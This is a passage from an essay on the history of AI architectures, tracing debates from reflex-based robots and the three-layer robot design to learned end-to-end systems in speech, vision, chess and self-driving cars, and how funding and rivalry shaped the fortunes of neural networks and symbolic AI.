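David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed that people and machines can do a surprising amount without reasoning. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), he gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A piece either fits or it doesn't, and placing one correctly never prevents the player from placing another. The player can therefore work from what is visible, without planning ahead.

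Other everyday tasks are different. Someone wrapping a parcel has to decide how many sheets of paper to use. Someone making tea for guests has to count them, check that there are enough cups and biscuits, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Simple reflexes might control the pouring, but the information needed to organise the task is not all in view.

Kirsh argued that such tasks require concepts. Having a concept includes being able to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether something else might have it. Concepts let people prepare for the future, predict what others will do and take advice. For example, someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect to see him on crutches and can recognise him from a distance. A robot made only of reflexes has no obvious way to use this news, because nothing it currently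 senses has changed.

Kirsh thought that conflicting desires would cause trouble too. A simple robot looking for a midnight snack could compare its hunger and thirst and act on the stronger. A useful household robot would also have to weigh taste, diet and appearance, and sometimes pass up food now for a better meal later. He doubted that designers could build a fixed order of priority that covered all these considerations.

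Brooks answered objections of this kind by writing that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, so his robots also deserved time to develop. This is a fair request, but it doesn't show that adding more layers would be enough. A designer could in principle build in a response to every situation, but Kirsh pointed out that the number of responses would be vast and that the designer would need concepts to work them out.

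However, Kirsh's argument does not require Shakey's design. He accepted that a machine might have concepts without passing recognisable symbols between its parts. If he is right, a capable robot needs some internal description of things it can't currently see, but that description need not be a list of formulas, and the planner need not be a separate module.

### Agents without bodies

Oren Etzioni questioned whether AI research needed robots, arguing in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a much cheaper one for experiments. He and his colleagues built "softbots", software agents that used the Unix operating system. Etzioni and Weld described a version in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994). Its actions included sending mail and transferring files, and its "sensors" were programs such as archie, which searched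 for files on public servers.

Softbots still had to plan with incomplete information and act before their plans were finished. But they had no camera images to interpret, because the computer already supplied file names and other text. Etzioni thought that perception and movement, which Brooks considered the essence of intelligence, were distractions from the central problems of AI. His work supports the classical division where symbols are readily available, but it doesn't address Brooks's objection about offices and roads, where they aren't.

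### Putting a planner above the reflexes

Brooks's approach also ran into trouble in robotics itself. Early subsumption robots moved around without collisions far faster than robots that planned every move. But Herbert, another subsumption robot, was very unreliable. According to Gat, a roboticist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, there is no record of Herbert completing its whole task flawlessly, and no later subsumption robot matched its abilities.

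Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, collected foam coffee cups and brought them to a light bulb. Its higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their results. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing, though their job was easier than that of Herbert, which had to find cans with a laser-based vision system. Their main drawback was that changing their task required rewriting the program.

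Around 1990, three research groups working more or less independently found a similar solution. They kept fast reflexes for controlling the robot, put a planner above them, and added a program between the two to manage the steps of a task. Gat, who led one of these efforts, explained the three layers by what each one has to remember:

| Layer | What it does | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Links sensors directly to motors, for example to follow a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly |
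| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviour to run, and responds when one fails | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Does slow work such as planning a route | Predictions about what will happen |

Each kind of memory can cause errors. A plan is a prediction, and it may be wrong if the world changes while the planner is still working. Gat joked about "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot takes a wrong turn but carries on with its plan, and someone has to chase it to press its emergency stop. But a robot with no memory can drive into a smooth wall, because the wall can reflect sonar away at an angle and go undetected. Remembering that the wall was there a moment ago could help the robot avoid it.

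In 1993 Gat's robot Alfred entered a contest in which it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map of the maze but no information about its starting position. Its controller found a wall and followed it, while the sequencer recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location matched, and then planned routes to the places where the pot might be. Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when it was near. It was the only robot to complete the event, and one person had written all the contest-specific code in three days. The deliberator planned by simple exhaustive search, which was fast enough because the maze was small and the lower layers handled the details of moving.

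Gat called the three-layer design the "de facto standard" in robotics. He had helped invent it, so he was not a neutral judge, but at least half a dozen robots had used some version of it. Roboticists adopted it because planners were too slow to steer a robot through a changing environment, and a robot with only reflexes could not easily take on a new task. Remote Agent divided work between its planner and executive in a similar way.

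Brooks rejected these hybrids. He thought putting symbolic reasoning on top of reflexes merely postponed the problems of symbolic reasoning, and he expected his own approach to extend to human intelligence. Most roboticists did not go that far, but Alfred's success did not fully refute his objection. Alfred started with a complete map, and people had specified the shapes of the maze's walls by hand. Gat acknowledged that the three-layer design largely ignored sensor processing, learning and world modelling.

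## How and why did learned systems replace the hand-built parts?

Carnegie Mellon's road-following programs of the 1980s used no three-dimensional model, but they still found the road first and then steered along it. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, replaced both steps with a single neural network, ALVINN. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a small range-finder image, passed them through 29 units, and produced a steering direction. ALVINN drove the university's test van for 400 metres along a wooded path at half a metre per second, about as fast as the best hand-written programs on the same vehicle.

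Few builders of self-driving cars followed Pomerleau over the next 25 years. In driving and most other fields, learning replaced the hand-built parts in two steps. Engineers first trained individual modules but kept the boundaries between them. Later they trained several modules together and sometimes removed the boundaries.

### Learning inside the boundaries

Speech recognition took the first step in the 1970s. Earlier programs relied on rules that experts had written about how sounds form words and words form sentences. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group estimated both from data. Their program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

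P(sound | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplied the first factor, the probability of the recorded sound if someone had spoken those words. The language model supplied the second, the probability of the words themselves. If a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" three times as well as "recognise speech", but "recognise speech" is a thousand times as common in text, the program still chooses "recognise speech".

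Both modules learned from data, but they remained separate, so a hospital could retrain the language model on medical reports without changing the acoustic model. Around 1990, IBM researchers applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for an English sentence that was probable as English and likely to correspond to the French. It learned the correspondences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

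The second step came with deep networks, which have many layers. By 2012, several laboratories had put one inside the acoustic model and kept the rest of the recogniser. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google presented Listen, Attend and Spell, a single network that turned sound into letters. It initially got 14.1 per cent of words wrong on Google voice searches, or 10.3 per cent with a separate language model, while the best modular system got 8.0 per cent wrong. By 2018, an improved version trained on 12,500 hours of speech had an error rate of 5.6 per cent, against 6.7 per cent for the best modular system.

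Google began replacing its modular translation system with a single network in 2016. It reported that the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors on average, based on people's ratings of simple, isolated sentences. In both fields, learned components had replaced hand-written rules decades before end-to-end systems replaced modular ones.

### Features that nobody designed

Until 2012, the leading image-recognition programs also had one learned part. A hand-designed part took measurements of each image, such as the directions of edges in every small patch. A classifier then learned which measurements went with which label. Training never changed how the measurements were made, so if they omitted a detail of the fur that distinguishes two dog breeds, the classifier could not recover it.

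AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, learned the measurements as well. It had 60 million weights and trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's top five guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

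The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks, two of which had seen additional images, so the comparison slightly overstates the design's advantage. On the 2010 contest's images, however, AlexNet got 17.0 per cent wrong, compared with 25.7 per cent for the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features. Most of the advantage therefore remains without the averaging and additional images. AlexNet's first layer learned 96 small filters, many of which respond to edges or patches of colour. People had designed similar filters by hand, but training could fit AlexNet's filters to the task and to the layers above.

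### A chess engine that kept its search

Stockfish, a free chess program that is stronger than any human, took only the first step. It chooses moves by alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and skips those that can't affect the choice. The search needs a number for how good each position is, and until 2020 this came from a hand-written evaluation that combined chess concepts such as king safety.

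In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that did the same job. According to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. The network learned to estimate immediately the score that a search would take longer to compute.

The search could use either evaluation, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. This is a score of 63 per cent, or a gain of about 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale. In slower games on more processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

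According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, Stockfish for a time used both the network and the hand-written evaluation, which it kept for positions where one side had much more material. This made the program faster and gained about another 20 points. In July 2023, the developers deleted the old evaluation. They explained, in a note reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), that it was probably the best of its class but unimportant for the program's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code, and the hope that it would provide useful inputs for the network had not been realized. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without it.

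The search is still separate from the network. For version 18, released in 2026, the Stockfish developers refined the search and gave the network new inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The separation works well in chess because little information is lost between the two parts. The program has an exact description of the board and the rules, and the search needs only a score for each position. People did lose the explanation of the score. In the old code, a programmer could see how much of it came from the king's safety and how much from the pawns, but the network's weights don't provide that breakdown.

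### When "clear" is the wrong answer

A self-driving car has no exact description of the road, so the information its perception module passes on matters much more. Suppose the module can report only "obstacle" or "clear", and engineers have trained it to be right as often as possible. It will then report "clear" whenever the chance of an obstacle is below 50 per cent. Suppose also that braking carries a penalty of 1, for the delay and discomfort, and a collision carries a penalty of 100.

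Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a dark shape ahead of the car is a person. The perception module outputs "clear" because that is the more likely answer, and the planner drives on because there is no reason to brake on a clear road. Each module has done its job properly. But if a collision counts as a loss of 100 and braking as a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Braking is better whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 1 per cent, so the car makes the wrong choice whenever that chance is between 1 and 50 per cent.

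Training the two parts together to reduce the system's overall loss removes the error. Collisions during training change the weights in both parts until the perception part reports "clear" only when the chance is below 1 per cent. Engineers first have to replace the two-word report with a number that can change gradually, because gradient descent can't get a useful slope from a sudden jump between words. Joint training therefore tends to widen the interface from the start.

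Engineers could also keep the modules separate and pass the probability across the interface. The planner would multiply 0.2 by 100, get an expected cost of 20, and brake. Lowering the module's threshold to 1 per cent would also make the car brake here, but that threshold is only right while the costs stay the same. In a car park, where a slow bump might cost 4, a 20 per cent chance has an expected cost of 0.8, so the car should keep going. Passing the probability gives the right answer in both places if it is accurate, meaning that an obstacle is present in about a fifth of the cases where the module outputs 20 per cent.

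The error in this example comes from a narrow interface, and engineers can fix it without giving up modules. Joint training has a stronger advantage when nobody knows what the interface should contain. An engineer can think of adding a probability, but would find it much harder to list everything about a pedestrian's posture that helps predict whether he will step into the road.

### Hangers, blocks and bottle caps

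*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), by Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much joint training helps on a real robot. The robot had to hang up a coat hanger, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle. A network turned camera images and the position of the robot's arm into motor commands.

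The researchers compared three versions, all starting with vision layers trained to locate the target object. In the first, the vision layers passed on only the object's estimated position. In the second, they passed on 32 "feature points", places in the image that the layers had learned to track. In both versions, the vision layers stayed fixed while the control layers learned. In the third, the vision layers continued training along with the control layers. The table gives the success rates for target positions the robot had not encountered in training.

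| Task (number of trials) | Position only | Feature points | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger (24) | 58.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Block in cube (36) | 0% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Toy hammer (60) | 18.3% | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| Bottle cap (12) | not reported | 58.3% | 83.3% |

The first version did badly because its position estimates were accurate only to about a centimetre, while many tasks allowed errors of just a few millimetres. Where all three results are available, most of the improvement came from passing on more information, as in the braking example. For the hammer, the feature points added 57 percentage points and joint training another 12. The larger percentage gain for the bottle cap represents only three more successes in twelve trials.

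Joint training helped more when other objects were in view. The success rate rose from 40 to 87.5 per cent for the block, and from 27.5 to 62.5 per cent for the bottle cap. The jointly trained network learned to track points on both sides of the bottle, including one on the cap, while the network trained only to locate the bottle tracked points along its right edge.

Even the jointly trained version began with separate training. Levine and colleagues took some of its initial weights from an image-recognition network, trained the vision layers to locate objects, and then trained the control layers alone. They found that training the control layers first kept the vision layers from losing useful features when joint training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training parts separately and then together, but it didn't compare this with joint training from scratch.

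### How much data a whole system needs

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has long defended modular design. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), two of its leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, argued that an end-to-end system needs far too much data to reach the reliability that driving requires.

Suppose a car is allowed to fail in at most one situation in a billion. If its true failure rate is twice that, engineers would have to examine about 500 million situations before they could expect to see one failure. With much less data, they couldn't tell this car from one that meets the limit. Training a system to meet that limit would probably take several orders of magnitude more data than this check.

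Separate modules let engineers estimate the rate of a rare failure by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a crash with another vehicle happens only if the detector misses the vehicle and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If the first happens once in a million situations, the second once in a thousand, and the two are independent, they happen together once in a billion. Engineers need far fewer examples to measure each of these rates than to observe the crashes.

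For three such conditions, each with a probability of one in a million and nearly independent of the others, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put the combined probability at about one in a billion billion. They also calculated how much data would support such a claim. If none of T conditions occurs in m examples, then with confidence 1 − δ each has a probability of at most

4 ln(T/δ) / m

With three conditions, about 23 million examples are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that each condition has a probability below one in a million.

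The result depends heavily on the assumption that the detectors fail almost independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this reasonable because a car directly ahead is close and therefore easier to detect. But a lorry lying on its side across the road might look unfamiliar to the camera, while the radar software filters it out as background because it isn't moving. If two detectors fail in mostly the same situations, having both is hardly better than having one, and 23 million examples would probably contain no joint failure that would reveal this. The calculation also assumes that the car almost never crashes when every module works correctly. This excludes the failures that most worry critics of modular design, in which each module works but the interface omits something important.

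The failure rates also multiply when the main driving system isn't modular. If an end-to-end network outputs a dangerous path once in a million situations, and an independent checker misses one dangerous path in a thousand, the combined failure rate is again one in a billion.

More recent theory also favours supervising the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies programs that apply the same learned step many times. The amount of training data needed does not grow with the number of steps if the examples show every step, but it can grow in proportion to that number if they show only the final answer. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), learning from final answers alone can also require an impractical amount of computation, even when the individual steps are simple.

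But in other tasks, learning only the final answer can be easier than learning each step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task whose first step is hard to learn but whose second step always gives zero, so a learner that needs only the final answer can output zero without learning anything. Similarly, a car that has to stop for any animal on the road doesn't need to tell a dog from a fox.

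Glasmachers (2017) showed in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that joint training can also fail for a different reason. He built chains of small identical modules, each of which had to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols, after passing it through four units. One module learned this easily, but each additional module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. When he stacked four of these modules on a network that could recognise handwritten digits, the combined system learned nothing. An untrained module distorts the corrections that reach the others, so with enough untrained modules, none can begin to improve.

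Glasmachers designed these chains to expose the problem and did not claim that they resembled practical systems. By then, engineers had trained networks with more than a hundred layers end to end by adding shortcuts that let corrections skip layers. Glasmachers also argued more generally that when engineers train modules together, nothing forces each module to do its intended job. A part labelled "vision" may take over some of the planning, and a diagram of the system would not show this. Drew McDermott had given a similar warning about procedure names in symbolic programs.

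### One network or several?

The chip maker Nvidia returned to Pomerleau's idea in 2016 with a much larger network, which learned to steer from about 72 hours of human driving. Recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car drifting out of its lane, so a network trained to copy them has few examples of how to recover. Nvidia's engineers added cameras on the left and right of the car and labelled their images with the steering needed to return to the centre. By the company's own measure, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical test drive, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. But 42HOW's *End-to-End* notes that the network controlled only the steering wheel and did not consider the route or speed.

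Companies that wanted a car to handle a whole trip generally kept the driving system in separate parts. *Knowledge accumulating* (2021) describes the most popular design of the time as one that people had divided into localisation, perception, planning and control. Much of the perception was already learned. In a June 2023 keynote, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, still described networks that predicted which space was occupied, where the lanes ran and what other objects were doing.

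Tesla has since switched to a single network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, as Elluswamy explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). One of his main reasons was that human preferences are difficult to write in code. For example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to set one penalty for driving through the puddle and another for using the wrong side of the road, and the second depends on how far ahead the car can see. His other main reason was that the interface between perception and planning can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception is.

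The puddle example is a good argument against hand-written planning, but a separate planner could also learn such trade-offs from human drivers. Only the point about the interface counts against keeping the planner separate, and a richer interface would partly answer that objection.

Tesla's network can still produce intermediate results on request, including a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in plain language. Tesla keeps these for debugging and because learning to predict them can improve the driving. But the car acts only on the control outputs, and Elluswamy called everything else "auxiliary". The list of objects could therefore correctly include a pedestrian while the control outputs fail to brake for him.

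Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, describes three large learned components in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The first quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The second is slower and interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third uses the results of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and corrections pass back through all three during training.

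Waymo's system is both modular and trained end to end. Waymo's Drago Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how they divide it. Waymo also tested a single model, EMMA, but found that it had poor spatial reasoning and required too much computing power.

Besides the embeddings, Waymo keeps readable descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which it uses to check proposed paths while driving, run large simulations and evaluate the car's behaviour. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says Waymo does this because even the best models sometimes hallucinate, and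 a car can't undo a mistake by starting again. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as itself based on AI, so passing its checks is not a proof of the kind that model checking provided for parts of Remote Agent.

Mobileye has kept more of the older modular design. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and different types of sensors that back each other up. The company also keeps a map built from many cars' data. It writes its safety rules by hand because it sees no need to learn basic safety principles from data. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the company is adding a slower layer to interpret the wider situation, above the one that makes immediate safety decisions.

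Mobileye and Tesla disagree about whether people should write down how a car balances safety against speed. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* argues that this balance must be transparent so that society can influence it through regulation. Tesla's Elluswamy thinks it depends too much on circumstances to express well in code. Both have a point, because a regulator can write down a minimum following distance but probably not how smoothly a car should brake at every speed.

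In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where the human driver has to supervise, Nvidia uses an end-to-end system for most of the driving and runs a classical perception and planning system, which it describes as safety-certified, in parallel as a safeguard. According to Tesla North's *Nvidia Announces New Self-Driving AI to Rival Tesla FSD* (2026), Nvidia's Alpamayo network has ten billion weights and turns video into a path for the car and a written account of its reasoning. Nvidia therefore keeps the readable results of classical perception for safety and uses the written reasoning to show why the network chose a path, although a plausible explanation may not be the network's actual reason.

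Readable results are less useful for tracing faults if the planner also receives information in another form. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes General Motors' design, in which the planner gets a readable list of objects and a map, but also embeddings. After the car makes a mistake, engineers can check the list for errors, but if the list was correct, they can't tell from it whether the planner responded to something in the embeddings.

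These accounts don't show which design drives best, because they come from companies promoting their own products and the cars differ in other important ways. For example, Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than the companies admit. Wayve, a British company, advertises a single network, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Wayve and Tesla expect simpler designs to win as the systems grow, a view that draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument about computing power.

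### Language without stages

The boundaries disappeared more completely in language software. Before the 2010s, a program that answered questions about a text usually worked in stages. It split the text into words, labelled each word's part of speech, analysed the grammar, identified names, and worked out what each pronoun referred to. Another part used the results to find an answer. Many of these stages had already switched from written rules to learning, but each typically needed its own hand-labelled examples.

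An early stage often had to make a decision before the program had the information to make it well. In "She ate the fish with a fork", the last phrase describes how she ate, but in "She ate the fish with bones", it describes the fish. A grammar module that has no information about forks or fish can easily choose wrongly, and if it passes on only its choice, the later stages can't correct it. A perception module loses information in the same way if it reports "clear" when there is a 20 per cent chance of an obstacle.

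A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) regards this as a form of supervised learning, in which a program improves by comparing its answers with correct ones. The correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label the grammar or the pronouns. Knowing about grammar and meals helps a network predict how "She ate the fish with" continues, and the same training improves its knowledge of both.

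Developers at first trained a separate copy of a network for each task. With Google's BERT, a language network from 2018, they trained one copy to find names and another to answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a single network that could attempt many tasks, including translation, summarising and question answering, without further training if the user described the task in ordinary language. It did not do all of these as well as specialised systems.

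Most language models still have one separate stage, a program called a tokeniser that cuts the text into short pieces before the network receives it. The pieces are often longer than one letter, which is one reason language models have miscounted the letters in words.

Traces of some of the old stages also appeared inside the networks. In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick found that information about word classes was easiest to extract from BERT's earlier layers, and information about what pronouns refer to from its later ones. This order roughly matched that of the old stages. But the layers' functions overlap and have no defined interfaces between them, so an engineer can't improve BERT's analysis of grammar by swapping in a new grammar module.

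## How far did money, hardware and rivalry decide the outcome?

Learned systems now do many tasks better than the hand-written parts they replaced, but that doesn't explain why most AI researchers gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s, or why symbolic AI lost much of its money and prestige more than twenty years before AlexNet. Some historians and sociologists point to grants, access to computers and personal rivalry. Two widely read essays by computer scientists instead point to the available hardware and the falling price of computation.

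### What Minsky and Papert proved

In July 1958 the US Navy held a press conference about the perceptron, an early neural network that it was paying the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt to develop. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

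Marvin Minsky of MIT had attended high school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences for years. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute from publications and interviews with people on both sides.

The perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed has a grid of input points. Each unit in a fixed middle layer receives input from a few of these points. An output unit adds up the middle units' weighted signals and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt had shown that training would find suitable weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert investigated which tasks have such weights.

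The simplest problem of this kind is "exclusive or", in which a unit should fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t:

- The unit must fire for the first input alone, so a > t.
- It must fire for the second input alone, so b > t.
- It must not fire when both are off, so t ≥ 0.

Therefore a + b > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, an error that no amount of training can correct.

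Minsky and Papert used similar reasoning to show that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each middle unit takes input from only a small patch. They drew a figure in two pieces that becomes connected if either its left end or its right end is changed, but stays in two pieces if both are. No unit takes input from both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the total whether or not the other is made. Either amount is enough to push the total over the threshold, so both together also push it over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program could do this task with very little memory.

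A network can compute "exclusive or" with an extra unit that fires only when both inputs are on and whose signal has a weight of −2, which cancels the two inputs. Neural network researchers already knew this, but they had no good way to train networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert proved nothing general about such networks. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

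Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, protested in 1970 that the simple perceptron was only a first step. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected. That second point is a good reply if the aim is to model human perception, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine to do the task. Block could only hope that more complex networks would do better once someone had the mathematics to analyse them.

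### Who had the money and the computers

By the time the book appeared, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for its networks in 1966 and turned to Shakey, the best-known robot of symbolic AI. The book can't have caused these departures, although many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s.

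Money and machines favoured the symbolic side. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran quotes, estimated that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of it went to a few centres, which could afford the large computers the work required. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA gave out this money without formal competitive review. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded it generously and later returned to its faculty.

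Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research for funding. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that its grants were typically 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt wanted to build a much larger machine but never found the money before his death in 1971. Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract it well before Minsky and Papert's book came out, partly because he wasn't promising a practical result.

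Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert had started their study when neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". In 1988, when networks were back in fashion, Papert acknowledged some hostility behind the book in *One AI or Many?*. He and Minsky had thought that misguided applications of neural networks were wasting money and effort. But he also wrote that more than half of the book reported favourable findings about perceptrons. He blamed the field's habit of judging a mechanism as good or bad for everything for making it almost inevitable that AI researchers would use the book as proof against all networks.

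Minsky had described the result with more satisfaction in 1981, saying that their book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons and was too thorough to leave students anything to do. Both accounts suited the fashion of their time, so neither is a reliable guide to what the two men intended in the 1960s. Papert's account and Minsky's interview with Olazaran do agree that competition for money was part of the motive.

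Olazaran argues that technical superiority can't explain who won, because the dispute was about which side was technically superior. He shows that the mathematics did not justify abandoning networks with several layers. But the lack of a training method was a real obstacle, which the researchers who left had run into themselves. Yovits, Rosenblatt's first supporter at the naval office, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time, even with more money.

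To some extent, the field ignored a solution that already existed, as it might have done if money and rivalry were the main cause. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, note that Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974 had described versions of backpropagation, but few AI researchers were looking for it by then. The method made multilayer networks popular in 1986.

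### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. He approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but not of joining them into a general science of intelligent machines, a field that included most robotics. One of his main technical objections was that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively as problems got larger.

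The report's criticism of search was sound, but according to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

Haigh found little sign of the international "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980 that many popular histories blame on Lighthill. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so this growth is compatible with cuts at a few large laboratories. The famous laboratories did have to give DARPA more military justification for their work, but Congress had imposed that requirement because of concerns about the Pentagon's influence on universities during the Vietnam War.

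Lighthill's report also fits poorly with the idea that funders always preferred symbolic AI to neural networks. Olazaran notes that the report gave research related to neural networks as much attention as symbolic work, and that such research remained relatively strong in Europe.

### The expert-system boom

Symbolic AI attracted far more money in the 1980s, when companies began to buy expert systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* estimates that one expert system, XCON, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation 40 million dollars a year by 1986, despite the work needed to maintain its rules. Governments spent heavily too. Japan began a ten-year project to build computers for logical reasoning in 1982. Britain's Alvey programme, announced in 1983, combined about 350 million pounds of public and private money for computing research,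 including AI. DARPA spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme.

Many developers used Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language Lisp quickly. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, charged about 70,000 dollars for its first model. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. That market had been worth around half a billion dollars, according to later histories. Symbolics' rival Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

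The crash was partly the failure of an expensive product, because customers could still run the same rules on an ordinary computer, and many did. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that programmers in the 1990s used much the same rule-based technique under the name "business logic", and that rules were also central to network security. But expert systems had also disappointed many buyers. Cardon and colleagues describe them as extremely complex and limited in performance. Expert systems also did little for speech or vision.

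The boom suggests that money does not fully explain the outcome. Symbolic AI had more funding than ever when neural networks made their comeback, and a billion dollars from DARPA did not keep it in the lead.

### Probability before deep learning

Neural networks did not immediately replace expert systems. Haigh describes a turn to probability and statistics that began well before deep learning and took two quite different forms.

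Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. These are diagrams in which people record what influences what, with a probability attached to each influence. For example, a flat battery makes it likely that a car's headlights are dim and that its engine won't start. If a driver reports dim headlights, the program raises its estimate of the probability that the battery is flat, and therefore that the engine won't start. A person can follow this reasoning through the diagram. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, the numbers are also consistent with the laws of probability. Pearl published his main book on the subject in 1988, and Russell and Norvig gave probability a prominent place in their 1995 textbook.

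Jelinek's speech group at IBM, by contrast, learned its probabilities from data. One of its largest sources was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. The numbers in such a model don't correspond to separate pieces of knowledge that an expert could check.

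Researchers could replace fixed logical rules with probabilities and still have a readable model. Less readable probabilistic models spread through language processing because they worked with large amounts of text and needed less expert labour. By about 1992, twenty years before AlexNet, they had displaced hand-written grammar rules as the usual way to analyse sentences.

### Counting citations

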